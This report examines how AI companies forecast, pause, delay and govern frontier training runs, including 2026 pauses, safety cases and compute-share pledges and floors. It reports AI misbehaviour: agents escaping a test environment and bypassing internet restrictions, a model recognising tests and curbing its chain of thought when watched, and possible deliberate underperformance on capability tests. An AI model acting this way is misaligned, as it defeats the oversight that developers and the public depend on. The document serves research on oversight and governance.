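Before a large training run, companies do small test runs and measure each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss often falls regularly enough as compute rises that companies can extrapolate the pattern, which researchers call a scaling law.

For example, three test runs might use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 1.30, 1.10 and 0.94. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is four-fifths as much. If the pattern continues, the loss will be about 0.81 at 1,000 units and 0.71 at 10,000. Together, the three tests use 111 units, about 1 percent of what the 10,000-unit run would need. The company could also do the 1,000-unit run first. If its loss came out at 0.86 instead of 0.81, the company would have discovered a problem using a tenth of the compute needed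 for the 10,000-unit run.

Developers can use small training runs to predict the final loss of a much larger one. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

However, loss is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A company can therefore know quite precisely how well its next model will predict text without knowing whether the model will be able to break into computer systems.

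The commercial value of a run is also hard to forecast. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two cases from 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it. According to SemiAnalysis, the run had gone well, but Anthropic used the model to produce training data for a smaller one that was cheaper to run. If SemiAnalysis is right, the compute wasn't wasted, but it didn't yield the product Anthropic had announced.

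### Stopping points

During a run, engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. They can test it, go back to it if something breaks, or end the run there. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and companies' precautions, explains in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading AI companies' safety policies provide for tests during training and set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

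The spacing of these tests matters. The first draft of OpenAI's safety framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra chips. Anthropic's early policy required tests after every fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the shorter interval because one important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. An increase of that size would include at least two of OpenAI's tests, but possibly only one of Anthropic's.

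A company is less likely to stop a training run the further it has progressed, and this is partly rational. Suppose a run costs $200 million and produces a model worth $250 million to the company. At the start, going ahead yields a net gain of $50 million. Once 80 percent of the compute has been used, finishing costs only another $40 million, for a net gain of $210 million. If the finished model would also cause expected harm of $100 million to other people, the company should not start the run, but by this calculation it should finish one that is 80 percent complete.

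People also tend to put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves, as Staw's students did. If the model turned out to be worth only $30 million, the company should stop rather than spend another $40 million to finish it. Managers who think of the $160 million already spent may finish it anyway. Both effects are reasons to hold the most demanding safety review before the run, or early in it, when stopping still saves most of the money.

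### The longest worthwhile run

A company that waits before starting can use better chips and better methods. In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Epoch AI worked out when this advantage outweighs the lost time. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, T years from now. It starts after s years and keeps the same chips and methods until the end. If the effective compute it can use grows at a continuous rate of g a year, the total for the run is proportional to

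e^(gs) × (T − s).

The first factor grows as the company waits, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T − s = 1/g.

Any run longer than 1/g would therefore do better by starting later and finishing on the same date. If g is 0.8 per year, the limit is 15 months. A company with two years until its deadline could train for all 24 months, or wait nine months and train for 15 with 1.82 times as much effective compute. Waiting gives it the equivalent of 27 months of training at today's rate.

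Epoch concluded that training runs were unlikely to last more than 14 to 15 months. In the first two rows below, chip performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years and better methods double the value of compute about every 16 months, which is close to Epoch's assumptions. The other two rows use the assumption in Gan's model that a company's compute doubles every six months.

| What improves while the company waits | g | Longest worthwhile run |
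|---|---|---|
| Chips per dollar | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips per dollar, and methods every 16 months | 0.80 | 15 months |
| Total compute every 6 months, and methods every 16 months | 1.91 | 6 months |
| Total compute every 6 months, and methods every 8 months | 2.43 | 5 months |

If companies' compute and methods are improving this fast, the limit has fallen since 2022. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4.5's final training run may already have been close to the lower figures.

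But companies no longer depend as much on choices made at the start of a run. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of its progress came from later stages of training. A company can use new chips and methods in those stages without starting again, so Epoch's argument applies less strictly to a run that can incorporate improvements along the way.

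The formula also gives no reason to postpone a run that is already shorter than the limit. A company with four months until its deadline gets the most effective compute by starting today, so any argument for waiting has to rest on something else, such as safety.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It cited its agents' escape from a test environment in July and early evidence suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

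OpenAI kept using some of its chips for smaller training runs and for tests of how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It also moved research into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. In mid-August, many other jobs were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded, and OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Getting secure computing first may have helped its safety researchers more than a larger share of chips they couldn't use.

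OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with the largest run. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted the run on August 28. "More evidence" is a weak condition because it doesn't specify how much is enough or what result would have kept the run on hold. OpenAI's rule for alerts during training is much more precise. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning of a likely serious security violation is false.

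In September OpenAI stopped again, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted the affected training run after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the condition again depended on the company's own confidence.

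OpenAI has since turned some of these responses into standing rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. An internal safety group may review these judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

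### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or training run is safe enough to go ahead with. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, mainly to decide whether to put a system into operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to earlier decisions, proposing that AI companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

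In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI companies could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unprecedented behaviour.

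According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers. They recommend removing tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether the model recognises tests, and setting a threshold for this that would block the run. They also recommend that developers use trained checkpoints to attack the run's containment, keep records that agents can't alter, and set up a monitor that can pause the run automatically.

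A safety case would have to connect such measures to a claim about the whole run. The company might argue that the model can't leave its environment, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time. Test results alone rarely establish the first claim. If a model tries to escape 1,000 times in tests and always fails, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, a million attempts during training could still lead to up to about 3,000 escapes. The company would need to show that attempts are rare, or that the other safeguards would catch a successful one. The test results are also weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

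Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). When the researchers told it that somebody would read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before it acts), it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a strict safety case, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait, because whoever wants to go ahead has the burden of proof.

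The AI Futures Project would go further and limit each company's assessed risk, perhaps to 1 percent a month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The project thinks even 1 percent might be hard to achieve, and companies may need plans in case a run produces a more capable model than they expected.

Such a system would reward a company for fixing a specific danger, such as by withdrawing a misaligned model, whereas a general slowdown would not. But the forecasters who proposed it worry that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to pay for research that makes AI safer years later.

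### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

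*Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from pretraining, RL and inference, and is using the delay to move more than 100 others. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It checks the safety of major new training methods before using them.

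Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). As with OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved its compute to the later stages anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including transferring researchers. Moving staff is better evidence of a real pause than the change of date, because outsiders can't see when the run would otherwise have begun, and the staff moves would be harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

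### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A delay before training gives a company time to prepare for a new model. It can also wait after training before letting the new model work on the next one. Exame reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research on its successors, and Amodei suggested that a law should start with 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though it is unsure of the exact number.

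How much these periods matter depends on how often a company finishes a new model. The table assumes that this happens every four months and that the wait begins when training ends.

| Waiting period | Average age of the best model that researchers may use | Share of the time when a newer model exists but is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 0% |
| 14 days | 2.5 months | 12% |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 5 months | About 50% to 75% |
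| Nine months | 11 months | 100% |

Two weeks is enough time for a company to run more tests, but it hardly changes which models do its research. Under the nine-month rule, researchers would always be working with a model at least two generations old. That would postpone the point at which an AI is capable of sabotaging research. The public would probably also get to use a new model before it worked on AI research, giving society more time to notice problems.

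The longer rule slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, and has little effect if AI contributes little. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development.

The length of the wait also affects who could adopt it. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so one that waited nine months alone could lose its lead. If all of them had to wait, the main concern would be China catching up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, because much of China's progress relies on American models and methods. A nine-month wait would slow development rather than stop it, so US companies could probably sustain it for a limited period.

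A waiting period would be harder to enforce than a pause, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would also like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. Developers could mislabel other work to qualify for those exceptions, just as they could to meet a promised compute share.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects to treating AI-assisted research as a danger in itself. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI. He fears that a broad campaign against the practice would hold back medicine and economic growth. His argument counts more against a fixed nine-month wait than against 14 days of testing. It also leaves open how a company can tell whether people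 are still in control when agents do much of the work. A waiting period would give the company time to find out.

### Pachocki's thresholds

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed shared limits that AI developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wants the industry to set a first limit, specify what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually agree on further limits. Free Press Journal reports that he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of such an achievement.

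The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss used in scaling laws. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss is −ln p, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

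| Loss | What OpenAI saw or expects | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful chains of thought | 40% |
| 0.76 | Answers to open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities, not yet known | About 50% |

These figures come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

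A company can apply a limit on loss before it commits the chips. In the earlier example, the forecast loss for the largest run was 0.71. If the industry had agreed on a limit of 0.75, the company would know that it had to plan a smaller run or meet the safety requirement first. A limit on compute would not account for improvements in method, which lower the loss without extra chips.

A limit on perplexity would also have restrained almost none of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, because most of that came after pretraining. Zvi notes that scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. Developers would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer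 that had agreed to it.

### Objections to holding back a run

The most common objection to delaying a run is that the company could lose its lead. 80,000 Hours argues that competitors can win over customers, investors and researchers every week that a company holds back a run. A six-week delay would use up more than a third of a four-month lead.

As in Gan's model, growth in compute makes up for part of the lost time. If effective compute grows at the rate in the third row of the earlier table, a run that begins six weeks late has about 25 percent more of it each day. It can then do the work of a 120-day run in about 96 days and finish 18 days late instead of 42. This makes a delay less of a setback for the company, but the delay also adds less time before the next gain in capability. A company that wants the full six weeks for safety work has to finish six weeks later, so it can't use all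 its new compute to catch up.

A delay can even protect a company's lead, because finishing first gains the company little if a rival can steal the model soon after training. Amodei gave the security of the model's weights as one of the main reasons for Anthropic's delay. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need to copy them to steal the model. This concern justifies waiting only while security is improving.

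Delaying a run also means that Anthropic gives up what a better model would have earned during the weeks its release is delayed. But it can use the reserved chips to serve customers in the meantime, since it has more demand than it can meet. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

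Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, warn that slowing AI could postpone new cures and other large benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they still want the US government to prepare to slow development if the risks prove serious. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee but speaks for himself, thinks preparation alone is probably not enough. He thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most.

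Fist and Khan's approach is less burdensome if the danger is still distant, but Christiano's is safer if companies would otherwise start a dangerous run before learning that they can't reliably stop it. The 2026 pauses support part of his argument, since OpenAI had to rebuild much of its research infrastructure before it could safely resume work.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies write and judge their own conditions. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks before they begin training and lets regulators block the training itself if the risk is unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports independent audits of these assessments,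 but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

Even without a regulator, a company can make its condition for starting the run harder to evade by publishing it before the delay begins. If the condition is only "We will start when we are satisfied with security", managers can lower the standard as the planned date approaches. A commitment to start only after an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to steal the model's weights would be harder to ignore. The test could still be too easy, but outsiders could criticise it before the run and check the result afterwards.

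## Promised and required shares of compute, and how to check them

A compute floor is a minimum share of compute reserved for a particular use. A company can promise one before other teams start asking for the chips, just as it can set its condition for starting a training run before it is tempted to weaken that condition. Governments could also impose floors by law. OpenAI made the best-known promise of a share in 2023, and people still disagree about whether the company kept it.

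### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*. They wanted to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Over those four years, OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work.

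Those qualifications were soon dropped. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests for extra chips were denied, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who made these decisions. The team published some research, but the shortage of compute held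 back its more ambitious ideas.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent.

The team's access to compute may also have depended on office politics. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned. They said that in Sutskever the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

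Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it still upheld the pledge, and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. But they promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. Under the later interpretation, OpenAI could also count compute used for that existing work.

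OpenAI and Fortune's sources could both be right. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI never promised to spread the compute evenly over that period, so it could have refused nearly every request in the first year and still meet its commitment.

### A fixed amount of a growing stock

The words "secured to date" matter a great deal because AI companies' compute grows so fast. Suppose OpenAI had an amount C in July 2023 and its stock was multiplied by g every year. After t years it would have C × gᵗ. Adding this up over four years of continuous growth gives a total of

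C × (g⁴ − 1) / ln g.

If safety research uses 20 percent of the original stock throughout, it gets 0.2C for four years, or 0.8C. Its average share of all compute is therefore

0.8 × ln g / (g⁴ − 1).

If the stock doubles every year, the share is 0.8 × 0.693 / 15, or 3.7 percent. If it triples, the share is 0.8 × 1.099 / 80, or 1.1 percent. Both growth rates are plausible. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 3.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and the $50 billion figure that Greg Brockman gave for 2026 would be about twice the 2025 amount.

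| Safety's share of all compute | Stock doubles yearly | Stock triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.9% | 11.0% |
| Second year | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Third year | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Fourth year | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| All four years | 3.7% | 1.1% |

The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is similar to the four-year averages, but the team existed for only about ten months, when the share should have been highest. If OpenAI had used the promised compute evenly over those months, safety would have received 12 to 15 percent of the company's total compute. If the team got 1 to 2 percent, either other teams used most of the promised compute or OpenAI postponed providing it.

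Postponing would have made the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI could have given safety research no compute for three years and then provided the whole 0.8C in the fourth. That would have taken 6.9 percent of the fourth year's compute if OpenAI's stock doubled every year, or 1.6 percent if it tripled. Safety researchers would have received the promised number of chip-hours but lost three years in which to build on the results.

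If OpenAI meant 5 percent of the original stock in each year, safety's average share over the four years would fall to 0.9 percent if the stock doubled yearly and 0.3 percent if it tripled. If OpenAI meant 20 percent of all its compute as the stock grew, safety would get more than five times as much as under the fixed amount with yearly doubling, and 18 times as much with yearly tripling.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because a company may have signed contracts for chips that it doesn't have yet. For example, OpenAI's contracts in July 2023 might have been enough to double its stock of chips a year later. In that case, 20 percent of everything it had secured would average 6.5 percent of its total compute if that total doubled every year, or 1.9 percent if it tripled every year.

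### What a checkable promise specifies

A company that wants others to be able to check its promise has to settle these questions in advance. The last column gives one possible set of answers.

| Question | OpenAI's announcement | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | All chip-hours available to the company, including rented ones |
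| Over what period? | Four years, with no schedule | Each quarter, with unused hours carried over for one more quarter |
| Which chips? | Not specified | Chips counted by the work they do, with the same reliability and connections as those used for capability research |
| What counts? | Work on aligning superintelligence | A published list of project types, with routine monitoring counted separately |
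| Who can refuse a request? | Not specified | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board |
| Who reports? | Not specified | An outside auditor, every quarter |

The usefulness of a team's share of compute can depend as much on the quality of the chips as on the percentage. Suppose a company has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones that do a third as much work per hour. If it gives safety research all the old ones, safety research has 20 percent of the chips but only 7.7 percent of the computing capacity. Even new chips may be unsuitable for experiments on large models if they are scattered across several data centres. Chips that a manager can take back at any time are also less useful for a three-week experiment.

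Who can refuse requests for compute matters because a company can announce a share for its researchers and still make them ask for each block of chips. If the people deciding on those requests also have to deliver the next product, they have a reason to say no. A guaranteed minimum protects a team only if the team can start its jobs without getting approval each time. The company can still stop an unsafe experiment, but it should then offer the team the same amount of compute for a different one.

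To report the share, a company needs to record which jobs ran on which chips and for whom. AI agents make this harder because they start many jobs themselves and may label them wrongly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. The records that such tools need would also help a company calculate its compute shares, and much of the work of reporting may therefore be worth doing anyway.

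### The AI Futures Project's floors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed two minimum shares of compute that the US government could impose on every leading AI company. Each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. At most 5 percent would then remain for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit organisations that do safety research.

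The customer floor lets companies keep earning money while they do less capability research. It would still be a drastic change. At Anthropic, the customers' share would rise from at most 27 percent to at least 70, and capability research would fall from perhaps 62 percent to 5. The group is confident that such aggressive measures would be good once AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether the measures would be good today.

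As a simpler emergency measure, the group suggests a customer floor of 100 percent. A company would have to leave idle any chips that customers don't need, so it could not train a frontier model. Its staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and it might generate training data to use after the pause. The group sees the 100 percent floor as a stopgap until regulators can allow training again.

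Companies could also evade the 70 percent floor by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data and then sells the data back. The records would show a sale to a customer, although the compute was used for research. So the group wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data. The second condition would hurt a company that improves its products by studying how people use them.

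### Publication as a check

To directly enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research, a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the company knows far more about both. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check mainly whether the company has published the research it did with that share. A company that uses the share for capability research pays for the chips and then gives the results to its competitors, so it has less reason to do it.

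Suppose an experiment needs $10 million of compute. The company gains a $15 million advantage over its rivals if it keeps the result secret, but only $3 million if everyone can read it. A company free to choose whether to run the experiment would do so if it could keep the result secret, but not if it had to publish.

Publication deters this less under a floor, because the company has to use the compute for something and can't save the $10 million. Even if its rivals also benefit, it might prefer an experiment that makes its product slightly better to a safety project that doesn't help the product at all. Publication also spreads any advance in capability to careless developers. This may be tolerable if the floor is low. The group would start at 5 percent because it wants a floor low enough to do no great harm even if companies in effect used all of it for capability research.

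Too much openness could make the safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments often use a company's newest models and production code, and a company that had to publish them would probably run its safety experiments on something older. Under the group's compromise, companies would publish all results by default and all code except parts approved in advance for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask an auditor to let them withhold more in a particular case, but the auditor would have to make sure that any capability progress was still made public.

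Regulators would adjust these rules until the compute produced safety results without much capability progress, and then raise the floor towards 25 percent. The group suggests that companies and the government try a floor of 5 to 20 percent soon, mainly to work out the details. A 5 percent floor is close to the share of compute that safety gets now. Anthropic's estimate for one week implies that safety got about 4 percent of all its compute, though much of that work might not qualify unless it was published.

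The group considers another method almost as good, in which auditors would judge whether the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using its findings in its own models. Regulators would then adjust the floor to account for that gain. Companies could keep their secrets, but the auditors would have to make the technical judgements that publication is meant to avoid.

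### How auditors would check

Even if AI organisations publish the amounts, somebody has to verify them. The AI Futures Project would give auditors from the government or independent organisations the same access as trusted employees. METR already has similar access at Anthropic for its own risk assessments.

An auditor could begin with the company's total compute, which is the denominator of any promised share. A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and its logs of completed jobs, idle time and repairs should add up to that number. If they add up to 190 million, the missing 12 percent matters more than any dispute about how jobs are labelled. The auditor would also need purchase and rental contracts, since a company could leave an entire data centre out of its count.

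Auditors can then check a random sample of the logs instead of reading them all. If they draw 300 chip-hours at random from those the company counts as safety research and find that all belong to published projects, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent went to other work. They could sample the customer share in the same way, but they would have to find out who the customers are and what they do with the output.

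Customers' privacy limits what auditors can read. The group suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because a company can shut down an AI auditor and erase its memory after the check. Auditors could also use network taps, which measure the traffic between chips, or cryptographic proofs that software has run as claimed. The group thinks that auditors inside the company, interviews with whistleblowers and heavy penalties would be enough for a US law, and that only an agreement between countries would need stronger technology.

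A floor is easier to audit than a limit on risk, because the audit relies more on counting than on judgement. A floor also makes it harder for a hostile government to single out a company, because the same percentages apply to every company. If an official takes a bribe to overlook a violation, the records may still show the violation, whereas nobody can prove that a risk estimate was dishonest.

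### Constant shares slow the wrong part

The AI Futures Project raises an important objection to its own floors. If capability research gets the same small share of compute throughout the takeoff period, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group thinks extra time is worth most late in the period.

Gan's equation for the pace of progress illustrates the problem. Suppose the floors leave capability research with 5 percent of compute, and spillover from safety research adds the equivalent of another 5 percent. The total of 10 percent is a fifth of the 50 percent in Gan's full-speed case. The company then takes 24.4 months instead of 15.1 to get halfway to the endpoint, but 3.7 months instead of 2.9 to complete the second half, so over nine of the ten extra months come in the first half. By the halfway point, the slower company has about three times as many chips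 as the full-speed company had at the same level of capability, which offsets most of the effect of its smaller share.

A government could respond by raising the floors as models improve. The group wants it to measure the capability of models regularly, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages. Companies might make their models do badly in these tests to avoid a higher floor. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the models on the tested tasks and looking for signs that the company had taught them to underperform.

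Raising both floors together would mean less early safety research, which Gan finds particularly valuable. To avoid this, a government could set the safety floor high from the start and raise only the customer floor later. The company would then do more capability research in the early months, when the danger is lower, without taking chips from its safety researchers.

### Moving compute only when a threshold is passed

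The Institute for Progress proposes that the government and the industry specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company then passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences against AI. The plan would not require companies to change their compute shares now, and it would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today.

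The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to prepare guidelines on how companies should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and compute quickly while keeping the companies commercially viable. The institute does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet, but thinks the planning itself would be useful.

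A threshold requires little of companies if the danger never arrives. This could appeal to people who disagree about how likely the danger is, since a sceptic who expects no company to reach the threshold has little reason to oppose it. A permanent floor, by contrast, takes compute from other uses every quarter, even if the extra safety research turns out to be unnecessary.

However, people may not recognise the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated coding, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A safety team also needs staff, software and experiments to make good use of a sudden fivefold increase in chips. A low floor before the threshold would give the team time to prepare, so the two approaches can be combined.

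Companies would also have to disclose more for either approach to work. The Institute for Progress asks them to publish how they use their compute, but advises against requiring this by law. Its example categories include the main stages of training, other research and commercial inference, but not safety research. Outsiders could use such figures to check a customer floor, but would need a separate safety category to check a safety floor.

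### A European duty and an American accord

The EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models has a safety chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, that applies to models that pose "systemic" risks. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and compute, to the people responsible for managing those risks. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the code sets no minimum share.

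The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company that left its testers too few chips to examine a dangerous model would therefore struggle to show that it complied. The definition gives much less support to a team studying how to align models that don't exist yet.

The code also makes it harder for one executive to control the whole process. The person who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, and somebody else must check that the process is adequate. But heads of research and product are among those responsible for managing the risks, so compute they receive for this purpose also counts. A company must record its key decisions on risk and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Those decisions could include refusing to give testers compute, although the public would not normally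 see this.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign may show compliance in other ways. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers for these models start on August 2, 2026. Regulators can now ask whether a signatory's resources were appropriate, but because the code gives no number, they will have to argue about each case.

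The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is weaker. It is voluntary, and press accounts of its terms mention internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no compute share. The auditors could check a minimum share if a company adopted one and gave them access to the records.

### Floors or discretion

A floor mainly protects work that is important every month but rarely urgent. Suppose each week has a 10 percent chance of an emergency, such as a rush of new users, and managers respond each time by borrowing the safety team's chips for four weeks. The team will then be without them about 34 percent of the time. Safety research can lose a third of its compute this way even if each loan looks like a reasonable exception and nobody decides on the total.

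A floor also lets researchers plan. They can start a three-month experiment without worrying that a product launch will interrupt it, and they can hire people who would otherwise doubt they would get chips. Without a floor, a team's compute may depend on having a powerful ally, as Superalignment's apparently did.

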